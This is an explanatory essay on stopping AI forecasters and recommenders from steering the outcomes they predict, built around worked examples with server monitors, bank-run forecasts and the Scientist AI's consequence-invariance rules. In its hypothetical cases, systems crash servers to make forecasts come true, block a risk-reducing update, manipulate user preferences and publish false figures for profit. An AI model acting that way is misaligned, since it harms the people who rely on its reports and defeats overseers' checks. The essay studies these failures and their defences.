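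Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a larger simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built. Small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever they saw. Each network learned by gradient descent for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This selection rewards networks whose users have become easy to predict.

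The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by being useful. They then computed the selection score as if preferences had followed a default. They tried three defaults:

- preferences stayed as they were at the start
- preferences changed as they would have under random recommendations
- each user's favourite type of article became slightly more popular with that user at every step

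Over 100 random seeds, all three defaults reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the one based on random recommendations worked slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

The drift didn't stop, however. Even a recommender that chose entirely at random changed preferences somewhat, because the simulated users came to like what they saw. Accurate recommenders showed each user the same topics more often and so changed preferences faster, whether or not they had an incentive to. The experiment is also an easy test in one respect, because the researchers had the simulator's rules for how preferences change and could calculate the default instead of guessing it.

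### Influence as a side effect

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method of removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. One example of harm is enough to show that a variable isn't stable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

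Measurement can break this assumption. Suppose the monitor can run a stress test that floods a server with requests. The test reveals exactly which servers would have failed anyway, but it also brings down half of those that would have survived. Outages rise from 20% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Under the path-specific objective, the monitor only has to forecast what an untouched server would have done. The stress test reduces its expected loss from 0.16 to zero, so it runs the test every hour.

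If the monitor had no way to crash the server, an ordinary reward for accuracy would have discouraged the stress test. With the test, the monitor would face a 50% risk at four servers in five, for an expected loss of 0.2, which is worse than the 0.16 for leaving the server alone. The path-specific objective removes the reward for making outages certain, but also the penalty for making them less predictable.

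To cover such cases, Carey defines a broader concept, the *impact incentive*. It exists on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable, for whatever reason, more than some chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. The graphical test requires the variable and a utility node to both lie downstream of the decision, but the path to the utility node need not pass through the variable. The stress-testing monitor has an impact incentive on Y but no instrumental control incentive, so a rule that covers only instrumental control incentives would permit it to triple the number of outages.

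### What the designer has to know

It may be impossible to learn from experiments what score a path-specific objective would give. Suppose the stress test gives a warning in 20% of the hours when the monitor runs it, and 20% of untouched servers fail. If the warnings pick out exactly the servers that would have failed if untouched, a monitor that reports 100% after a warning and 0% otherwise has a loss of zero. If the warnings are independent of those failures, the same reports have an expected loss of 0.32. The firm can't tell by experiment which is true, because no server can be both stress-tested and untouched in the same hour.

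The effects of a permitted causal route and a forbidden one are hard to separate when the routes share steps before they diverge. Here both begin with the extra load on the server, which produces the warning and also causes outages. Farquhar and colleagues conclude, from a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, that experiments can't identify these separate effects in their general model beyond a single time step. A simulator can, because it can replay the same hour with and without the stress test. The pure forecaster avoids the problem because its report goes directly into a known scoring formula, and hiding the report doesn't change that formula.

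In practice, a designer may have to use a model to estimate what Y would have been. That estimate mustn't depend on anything the monitor's act has affected. Suppose the model estimates whether an untouched server would have failed by counting error messages in the log. If the monitor crashes the server and the crash fills the log with errors, the estimate will shift towards failure, and "failure certain" will score well again.

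Armstrong and Gorman find a related fault in a mobile game that matches new players against stronger opponents carrying an expensive weapon, such as a mace, so that the losers will want to buy it. The designer tells the system to predict purchases as if the players' ranking of the weapons had not changed. But a player who loses to a mace also learns something about how to use one. The new ranking and the new skill always appear together in the data, so a model can fit the data perfectly by attributing the purchases to skill alone. Holding the ranking at its old value doesn't change that model's predictions, so the system keeps matching new players against opponents with maces.

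One of the framework's developers replied that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced as a side effect, which is why they had added "instrumental" to the name. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, since the system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable. If the substitute model is wrong in this way, the trained system behaves as though the link cut in the diagram were still there.

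The diagram can also be wrong from the start. If the designer leaves out the arrow from test requests to outages, the stress-testing monitor will pass even the test for impact incentives. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships have to be known, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. A diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is, so a gain of 0.8 and a gain of a millionth look the same.

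Two diagrams of the same system can differ in whether they show an incentive to control the state of the world. In Q-learning, a common training method, a system learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw it as an agent that maximises future reward, the path from action to reward passes through the next state of the world, so the diagram shows an incentive to control that state. Carey also draws it as an agent that maximises the estimate itself, an example he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. In this diagram, the path from action to estimate bypasses the next state, so the incentive does not appear. The system is the same in both diagrams, and its effects on that state may still be finely tuned to its reward. An auditor should therefore find out what rewards produced the monitor's estimates before accepting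 a diagram in which outages are only a side effect.

### Penalising change instead

An *impact penalty* leaves the real outcome in the score and charges the system for moving it. For the monitor, one such objective is to minimise

Brier loss + λ × |q − 0.2|,

where q is again the chance of an outage and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ below about 0.03, the monitor still crashes the server. Between 0.03 and 0.78 it reboots it, and above 0.78 it leaves it alone. The best report is the true risk in every case, so the engineers never read a forecast of 20% for a server whose risk is really 2%.

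But the penalty gives the monitor a new reason to control outages. Suppose the engineers plan to install an update that lowers the risk from 20% to 2%, and λ is 1. If the monitor allows the update, its expected loss is 0.0196 + 0.18 = 0.1996. If it blocks the update, its expected loss is 0.16. Carey notes that an impact penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable it protects, because the system gains by holding that variable near its baseline. A path-specific objective gives the monitor no reason to block the update.

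*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls this behaviour *interference* and attributes it to using the starting state as the baseline. Measuring change against what would have happened if the system had done nothing removes this reason to block the update, because the update would have gone ahead anyway. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the system undoes its own good work. In the paper's example, an agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back. Similarly, if a monitor earned a bonus for a useful alarm that led engineers to cut the risk from 30% to 5%, it could then reduce its penalty by damaging the server until the risk was 30% again. To prevent this, the paper compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the baseline already includes the benefit of an earlier alarm.

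Some penalties protect options instead of a particular variable. *Low impact agency* (2023) groups two well-known ones together. *Relative reachability* penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach, and *attainable utility* penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. These penalties are poorly suited to a rule about measurement. If engineers can restart a crashed server within a minute, the crash removes hardly any options, but it still causes an outage and makes the monitor's forecast come true.

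Penalties have a practical advantage when they compare rates instead of individual cases. The firm can run the monitor on a randomly chosen half of its servers and compare outage rates between the two halves, without knowing what each server would have done otherwise. Carey recommends a penalty where people have a clear idea of how the variable should behave and want to prevent any drift from it, and a path-specific objective where they object only to deliberate manipulation. A firm can reasonably set a target for outages, but a newspaper that publishes bank forecasts has no such target for its readers' opinions of a bank. A forecaster penalized for changes in those opinions would have a reason to counteract accurate news from anyone else.

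## Training a predictor without feedback from its consequences

To find out whether outages are only a side effect of what a monitor does, an auditor has to ask how the firm trained it. A rule against influence could apply directly to training. It would allow the monitor's answers to have effects, but forbid the developer to let those effects determine which monitor training produces. A training process that meets this standard has *consequence invariance*, meaning that it never favours a predictor for the effects its deployed answers would have. One practical advantage of such a rule is that an inspector can read training code, while the effects of a forecast are spread across thousands of depositors.

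### How selection can undo a short-sighted design

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that how a developer chooses among learners can matter as much as the loss each learner minimises. They built two "unit tests", tiny problems in which a learner can improve its results either by doing the task well or by changing the data it receives next.

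In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero for both then has an expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second has an expected squared error of about 1.25, all of it from the second number.

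Ordinary gradient descent passed this test because it only compares each prediction with the current numbers. The researchers then added *population-based training*, the kind of outer loop used in the recommender experiment, where copies of the best learners regularly replace the worst. The loss stayed the same, but learners in large populations often made the manipulative prediction.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −½. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, which should make it defect. It did so without the outer loop, but when population-based training was added as that loop, it often cooperated, especially when the population was large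 and selection frequent.

Selection had this effect even when it took place after every step, which is too often to reward patience directly. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was responding to a correlation between successive moves. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier move when the outer loop compares scores. Q-learning made a similar error without an outer loop, and 10 of 30 runs settled into mostly cooperating. The researchers had started the learner in the cooperative state and given it an artificial memory of defecting with a bad result. Without this setup, it always learned to defect.

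Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that invests in the next step leaves the benefit to another learner. With context swapping, all the Q-learning runs passed. With population-based training, cooperation fell nearly to its ordinary level in most settings, but ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later borrowed, context swapping had no noticeable effect on how fast users changed. Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to that setting because the users in different copies become less alike, so a good recommendation in one copy may be a poor one in another.

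These toy problems were built to make manipulation easy to learn, but they still show that inspecting the loss isn't sufficient. A developer can write a loss that ignores consequences and then reintroduce their influence when tuning the settings or choosing which version to ship.

### What the training process may not use

Bengio and colleagues extend the ban to all of these choices. Their paper is about the *Scientist AI*, a system that the Montreal nonprofit LawZero is developing. It responds to the worry that systems which learn by imitating people and optimising for outcomes can acquire goals that nobody gave them, as LawZero explained when it announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

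The core of the design is a predictor that takes a question and returns a probability. It learns from a fixed set of records, D, to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*. Computing the posterior would require assigning every possible account of the world a starting probability, the *prior* P₀, and reweighting each account by how well it explains D. Nobody can do this exactly for questions in ordinary language, so training minimises an objective J that is zero only when the predictor's answers match the posterior.

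The records have to be prepared so that, for example, a newspaper's claim that a bank is sound appears only as something the newspaper printed on a certain day. The predictor then has to infer whether the bank is sound. The aim is for the predictor to explain what people write, including their motives, without adopting those motives. The paper gives requirements for this step but does not yet give a finished algorithm.

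The central requirement is that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. This applies to the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing a *checkpoint* (a saved version of the network). It rules out reinforcement learning on what happened after people read a forecast, and shipping the checkpoint that did best in live use. The predictor can still learn about consequences. For example, training may correct it for failing to see that a forecast of 90% would start a bank run, as long as training doesn't favour it for starting or preventing runs.

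The developer may add results from live use to the training data for a later predictor. If a bank fails this week, next year's predictor can learn from the failure and from the forecast that came before it. But the developer may not use the accuracy of this year's forecasts as a reason to keep this year's predictor. This distinction is clear in principle but would be hard to maintain in a business. A firm that sells several forecasters and drops the ones with the worst live records is doing population-based training by hand. The paper forbids this too, since it rules out letting deployment outcomes influence the selection of future predictors. But customers have the same effect when they switch to the forecaster with the best record, and rules about training code don't apply to them.

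Bengio and colleagues offer one way to write a suitable objective:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past stands for the predictor's beliefs about the records and what caused them, and Q_future for its predictions about later events. The symbol sg is a *stop-gradient*, a machine-learning instruction that passes a value along but prevents training from changing it by that path. Without it, training could improve the second term by distorting the account of the past. The bank forecaster would use only the records to determine why earlier banks failed, and then work out what those explanations imply for this bank. The construction assumes that the causes at work in the future also operated in the past.

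### Relabelling the future

The requirement bans selection "because of" consequences, but an equation doesn't show why something was selected. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a formal definition based on symmetry.

Suppose next week could go in 100 equally likely ways, and the bank has a run in 10 of them. Now shuffle the 100 futures and leave the past alone. The label "a run" lands on some other set of ten futures. Let σ be any such relabelling, as long as it preserves every prior probability and changes nothing about the records or their causes. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

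Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In other words, it gives an event the same probability as any other event that the relabelling could turn it into. Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled one. An objective is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ). A training process is invariant if each step is as likely after relabelling as before it,

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

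where ν gives the probability of moving from one predictor to the next.

The Bayesian posterior passes this test. The records belong to the past, so σD = D, and

P₀(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy, σx, σD) / P₀(σx, σD) = P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D) = P₀(y | x, D).

The middle step holds because σ preserves prior probabilities. In the example, ten futures out of a hundred count toward the posterior before the shuffle, and ten do afterwards.

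An objective that rewards a particular outcome can't be invariant to swapping outcomes. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but one tends to bring about event A and the other event B, where A and B had the same prior probability. If the objective scores the first predictor higher because it leads to A, then swapping A and B must reverse the ranking. But an invariant objective gives the same values after the swap, so it can't have scored the first predictor higher for that reason.

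That argument deals with a preference for one outcome over an equally likely one. A preference for predictable outcomes is harder to detect. At the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, training on live outcomes rewards reports of 0 and 1 equally. Swapping runs and quiet weeks turns one of those reports into the other and leaves the expected loss unchanged, so this swap can't expose the reward for extreme reports, though other relabellings might. The informal requirement forbids such training outright, but Bengio and colleagues leave its exact relation to the formal requirement for future work, and they haven't shown that the stop-gradient objective meets the formal requirement.

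Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a monitor that answers 50% to every question is perfectly invariant. A network with random starting weights is almost certainly not invariant, because its errors will be lopsided in some way, so the paper requires invariance of the training process rather than of the predictor at every stage of training.

### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the definition prevents with a marker that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes a probability q that the marker will go right. The world then obeys the forecast within limits: the chance of a step to the right is q if q lies between ¼ and ¾, and more extreme forecasts have the same effect as the nearer limit. Every forecast from ¼ to ¾ therefore comes true. (The inequality in the paper's formula points the wrong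 way. As printed, it makes the chance of a right step 1 − q, so only a forecast of ½ would come true, which contradicts the paper's own description.)

A predictor could hold the marker near +5 by forecasting ¾ whenever it is to the left of +5 and ¼ whenever it is to the right. All these forecasts would be correct, so nobody could detect a problem by checking their accuracy.

The definition does find fault. Consider the relabelling that swaps left and right, both in the random draws and in the published forecasts. If the prior treated all possible forecasts as equally likely, this swap preserves it, and an invariant predictor must satisfy

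Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

at every position z. The predictor that aims for +5 forecasts ¾ at position 3 and also at position −3. Those two figures should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.5.

A predictor that steers the marker to zero passes, because it forecasts ¼ at 3 and ¾ at −3. In the long run, the predictor keeps the marker an average of one step from zero, whereas constant forecasts of ½ would let it wander about eight steps away within 100 steps. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the swap does not protect a target that it leaves in place.

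The same equation also allows a predictor to push the marker away from zero on both sides. Suppose something bad happens when the marker gets 20 steps from zero in either direction. This takes 400 steps on average with constant forecasts of ½, but only about 39 with forecasts of ¾ to the right of zero and ¼ to the left. An invariant predictor can't choose the side on which the harm occurs, but it can make the harm happen about ten times sooner.

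More symmetry gives more protection. If the marker moves around a clock face and a random draw after deployment decides where it starts, every rotation of the clock is a permitted relabelling. An invariant predictor therefore can't steer the marker to any particular hour. Few events that people care about have so many equivalents. Swapping a bank run with a quiet week is a permitted relabelling only if the two are equally likely given the past. According to the paper, protection depends on how many relabellings turn the harmful event into separate events that the predictor's questions can describe, but it doesn't estimate that number for any real harm.

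Whether a predictor counts as invariant also depends on the prior. If the prior had given probability 1 to the predictor publishing exactly the forecasts that hold the marker near +5, those forecasts would match the posterior, and the steering predictor would count as invariant. The definition is neutral only relative to a prior, so whoever chooses the prior could build a preference into it. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours short descriptions, and their argument does not cover deliberate tampering with the prior or the data. They also say that invariance is hard to certify by questioning a finished predictor, because proving a violation requires finding a relabelling that moves the event concerned.

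### Someone still has to choose what to publish

Even a perfect predictor can't give a single answer to "How likely is a run on this bank?" until it knows what probability the newspaper will print. Bengio and colleagues treat the published answer as an intervention, so the predictor can give a separate answer for each figure the newspaper might print. For the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the answer is f(p) if the newspaper prints p. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Scientist AI* that training use only questions that specify the published figure, so that the predictor never chooses an answer that influences the outcome.

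Bengio and colleagues call the accuracy of such answers an open problem, and the bank example shows why. A predictor that learns only from records has to infer how depositors would react to its forecasts from how they reacted to other people's. If those forecasters gave high figures to banks that were already weak, the records mix the effect of the forecast with the effect of the weakness. In the earlier example, this made an influence of 20 points look like 58. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the records. That would teach the predictor that forecasts have effects, but depositors with their savings at risk may react quite differently from people in a staged exercise.

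A separate program, the *scaffold*, picks the figure to publish. It looks for a q that satisfies the *performative consistency constraint*,

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q̃ is the published answer. The figure has to be one that the predictor would still give after taking its publication into account. This is the fixed-point condition again, with the predictor's belief in place of the true probability. A *guardrail*, the comparison with silence described earlier, can then withhold the figure.

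At this bank, only a forecast of 50% meets the constraint. The system can publish it, which makes the chance of a run 50%, or stay silent, which leaves the chance at 10%. With the earlier threshold of 1, the guardrail would keep the system silent, so depositors would get no forecast. The guardrail would allow the counterfactual oracle's forecast of 10%, but that forecast does not meet the constraint.

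*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed that the predictor should have no freedom in its output and should always give the best available estimate. But when several forecasts would each come true if published, something still has to choose among them. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct, Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold pick the one with the least predicted harm. It would publish 10%, compared with a risk of about 8% if the newspaper published nothing. Fornasiere and colleagues mention another option, which is to ignore consequences and choose the forecast that commits the least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the newspaper would print 60%, and depositors would face six times the risk they would face under the 10% forecast.

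*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, studies an oracle that adjusts its forecast to match its beliefs, with a stop-gradient on the forecast's effect on the world. Like a forecast under repeated retraining, the oracle can settle only at fixed points. Without a scaffold, its starting position and the details of the search determine which one. Treutlein and Hudson think this is safer than letting the oracle pick the fixed point that scores best, but they would prefer oracles that predict only what they can't influence.

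The server monitor has no fixed point if its engineers move the traffic whenever the reported risk is 20% or more. In this case, the paper allows the scaffold to publish the figure closest to being consistent. If it reports just under 20%, the engineers go home and the risk is 30%, so the report is wrong by about ten points. If it reports exactly 20%, the engineers move the traffic and the risk falls to 5%, so the report is wrong by fifteen. A scaffold that chose by consistency alone would publish the first figure, leaving the risk at 30%. The guardrail wouldn't intervene, because the risk would also be 30% if nothing were published. A scaffold that also weighed predicted harm, as the paper permits, would publish 20%.

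The complete system therefore does choose reports for their effects. Bengio and colleagues accept this, provided that every such choice follows explicit criteria that people have audited. Such criteria are an improvement on a preference hidden in a network's weights, because a regulator can read an instruction to prefer the forecast with the lowest risk of a run, and object to it.

### Could training still produce a manipulator by accident?

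Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on old records can't improve its score by influencing events. This is a good reason to doubt that training for accuracy would reward a capable system for manipulating events to make them easier to predict. But a network could still acquire some aim by chance and keep it because it barely reduces accuracy.

For that case they prove a bound. They call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit. At any stage of training,

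P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share at any level of loss. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but according to the paper, neither number can be computed directly in practice. Consequence invariance bears on C because, if no training signal points towards the dangerous predictors, training should concentrate on them only by coincidence.

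The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 missed warnings per user. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

The authors present this number as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number means very little without it. Neural networks use the same internal features for many questions, so a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a thousand at some level of loss had that belief, R would be at least 0.001. The authors concede a version of this in an appendix, where they say the rarity can collapse if harmful errors line up with changes to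 the network that barely affect the loss. Experiments could refute a small R by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't establish that R is small.

As another defence, the predictor can break an answer down into hypotheses stated in words, each with its own probability. A hidden aim should be harder to maintain through a chain of explicit claims. Bengio and colleagues admit that beliefs the network never puts into words could escape this check. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Scientist AI as one component, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

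The theorem also barely applies to the bank, because it concerns harms that need many coordinated mistakes. A single correct forecast of 50% can make a run five times as likely without anyone making a mistake, and the guardrail is the only safeguard against that.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Critics of the Scientist AI have argued that it would be too easy to convert into the kind of system it is supposed to replace. Rob Wiblin raised this objection with Bengio in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said someone could ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal, then take the action with the highest probability. For example, a trader who has bet against the bank could ask about each possible forecast, learn from the predictor's honest answers that printing 100% gives a 90% chance of a run, and get the 100% forecast into the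 newspaper.

Bengio agreed that the conversion is possible and plans to use it by asking for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio worries that a search through many actions will turn up the ones the predictor is wrong about. The proposed remedy is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each answer is and have the system reject questions whose answers are unreliable. This may well help against errors, but it doesn't address the trader, who doesn't need the predictor to be wrong. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse from their guarantees, and Fornasiere and colleagues would handle it by restricting access and having a second copy of the system filter out harmful questions.

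Another objection is that a predictor confined to old records will fall behind systems that run experiments and gather their own information. The paper's reply is that the scaffold can search, run code and call other tools, provided that any learned component that chooses among tools is rewarded for better predictions and not for effects on the world. For a server monitor, those tools might include the stress test that reveals which machines would have failed but knocks out half of the others. If so, a component rewarded only for better predictions has an incentive to run the test every hour. Training the predictor without feedback from its consequences wouldn't prevent those outages, so the scaffold would need a separate rule about what its tools may do to the servers.

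## What definitions of intention and manipulation add

The monitor that runs a stress test every hour triples the number of outages, but it runs the test only to get information. It seems wrong to treat it like a monitor that crashes servers to make its forecasts come true. Perhaps the rule should forbid only influence that a reporter intends, or only influence that manipulates somebody. Existing laws differ on whether intent is required. Market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The European Union's AI Act targets techniques that somebody uses "purposefully", a word that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) connects with intent. Somebody has to define intention or manipulation for a machine before a rule for reporters can use it.

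### When a forecaster intends a bank run

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention by what would have changed the agent's mind. In its example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if it couldn't affect whether Rufus dies, but he would still plant it if it couldn't affect whether Sibella dies. He therefore intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's.

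Ward and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this idea. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other course of action would make the other course at least as good. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative from a *reference set*, a list of things it could have done instead. The agent intends the outcome of Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}],

where U is the agent's utility and Y_π means that Y turns out as it would have under π. An agent can also act for several reasons together, so the full definition allows Y to be a set of outcomes. The set has to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would make the alternative as good. Without that condition, any side effect could count as intended by being listed alongside the real aim.

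In the bank example with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, suppose a hypothetical forecaster's owner runs a fund that has bet against the bank. The forecaster earns 10 points if there is a run and loses 1 point for publishing a false figure. The honest forecast of 50% earns it 5 points on average. A forecast of 100% makes a run 90% likely and earns 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points on average, so the forecaster publishes 100%. If it had published 50% but runs had still happened in exactly the weeks when they would have followed a forecast of 100%, it would have expected 9 points. It would then have had no reason to publish the false figure, so it intended the run.

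Suppose the panic also ruins a café next to the bank. The café's ruin is a side effect, because even if the café were certain to close anyway, the honest forecast would still earn only 5 points and the forecaster would still publish 100%.

The definition also separates the runs the forecaster intends from those it doesn't. Over 100 such weeks, 50 runs would follow if the forecasts were honest and 90 if they were false. If the false forecast never prevents a run, the forecaster intends only the 40 extra runs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version can go wrong here, because it treats the best outcome the agent thinks possible as the intended one. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that earns a reward whenever a user watches a video. Its best outcome is a user who falls asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. The older definition implies that this is the only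 viewing the recommender intends, whereas the newer one lets an agent intend only what it believes it can affect.

Another invented forecaster has no stake in the bank. It earns a point for publishing the correct figure and nothing otherwise, so it publishes 50%. Even if the runs that follow were guaranteed, a forecast of 10% would still be wrong and earn nothing, so this forecaster doesn't intend the runs. But if it had published nothing, the chance of a run would have been 10%. Its honest forecast therefore adds 40 percentage points, as much as the fund's forecaster adds by publishing 100% instead of 50%.

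A rule against intended influence catches only the fund's forecaster. That may be fair if the purpose is to decide whom to punish. But the rule doesn't help a regulator who wants to know how the bank would have fared without any forecast, because the honest forecast also changes the chance of a run. The rule would also miss the stress-testing monitor, because the monitor would run its tests even if the outages were going to happen anyway.

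Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a *degree of blameworthiness*, which doesn't depend on intention. For an action a and an alternative a′, it starts from

δ = max(0, P(run | do(a)) − P(run | do(a′))).

Compared with silence, the honest forecast of 50% scores 0.4 and the false forecast of 100% scores 0.8. Multiplying δ by (N − extra cost of a′)/N adjusts for an alternative that would have cost the agent more, where N sets how much cost matters. If silence would cost the newspaper half of N, both scores halve. The probabilities needn't be the agent's own. In the paper's example, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, and the right probabilities are those the doctor would have had after reading them. This measure suits a rule about measurement better than intention does, because it accounts for how far Y moved and gives a lower score to a monitor that had only costly alternatives.

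### How the model can change the verdict

Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on the alternatives in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values schools and clinics equally. He funds a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics instead of one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. If the reference set includes the other programme, he intends to support only schools, because he would switch to that programme for its extra clinic if 5 schools were guaranteed either way. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he intends to support both. They prefer the second answer and often take doing nothing as the natural comparison. Anyone who applies the definition to a reporter therefore has to choose a default action for comparison.

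Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one person stops it before it kills five. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the person's death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the death too. The same applies to a bank run in which the fund profits as soon as depositors start withdrawing and the share price falls. If the model separates the withdrawals from the bank's collapse, the forecaster intends the withdrawals, and the collapse is a side effect. A rule against intended collapses would therefore give a developer a strong incentive to model the two separately.

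An outsider also can't see what a system believes, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that fixes an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the test matches the original definition for an agent that always adapts perfectly and changes course only for a strict gain. They apply it to a game-playing system that learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin always was during training. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the system, it still ran to the end. So getting the coin, which training had rewarded, wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

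They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 simply agreed when the user had already suggested a banana, but went on hinting when the user suggested an apple. This is consistent with GPT-4 intending to elicit "banana" and not "apple".

The test worked less well in another conversation. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating or made it give more weight to harm. These are single conversations, but they show how hard it is to hold an outcome fixed in a prompt without changing anything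 else.

With forecasters, an auditor could easily blame the wrong one. Suppose the auditor tells both of the invented forecasters that a run is certain whatever they publish. The honest one moves from 50% to 100%, because that is now the correct figure, and so appears to have intended the runs. The fund's forecaster was already publishing 100%, so it doesn't change its figure and appears innocent. The auditor should instead hold the *chance* of a run at the level that each forecaster's own report produces. If the fund's forecaster is told that the chance is 90% regardless, it drops to 90%, since a false figure would now lose it a point and gain it nothing. If the honest one is told that the chance is 50% regardless, it still publishes 50%.

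### Four accounts of manipulation

Manipulation looks like a more promising test for reports, because it concerns how a message influences its reader. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, lists tactics such as guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and making people doubt their own judgment. Philosophers don't agree on what these tactics have in common.

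One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. But guilt trips are manipulative too, and someone who gives in to one has usually thought about it first. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment while caring nothing about it. The voters reason well, but the politician still seems to manipulate them. The proposal would also count much ordinary testimony as manipulation, since people often accept it without thinking it through. Its defenders can make the weaker claim that manipulation bypasses *conscious* reasoning because the target doesn't notice it.

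Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Nagging is a difficulty for this view because nobody fails to notice it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. The buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still be influenced by the smell.

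The philosopher Radim Bělohrad replies that the manipulator's intent has to be hidden, even if the influence is visible. Carroll and colleagues instead classify influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. This works poorly for nagging, because Carroll and colleagues also describe coercion as leaving someone with a single acceptable option, and a person who is tired of nagging still has others.

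Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if exposing an influence stops it from being manipulation, potential victims seem responsible for exposing it. Exposure may not protect them. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points to growing evidence that labels telling people they are talking to an AI can deepen their trust in it.

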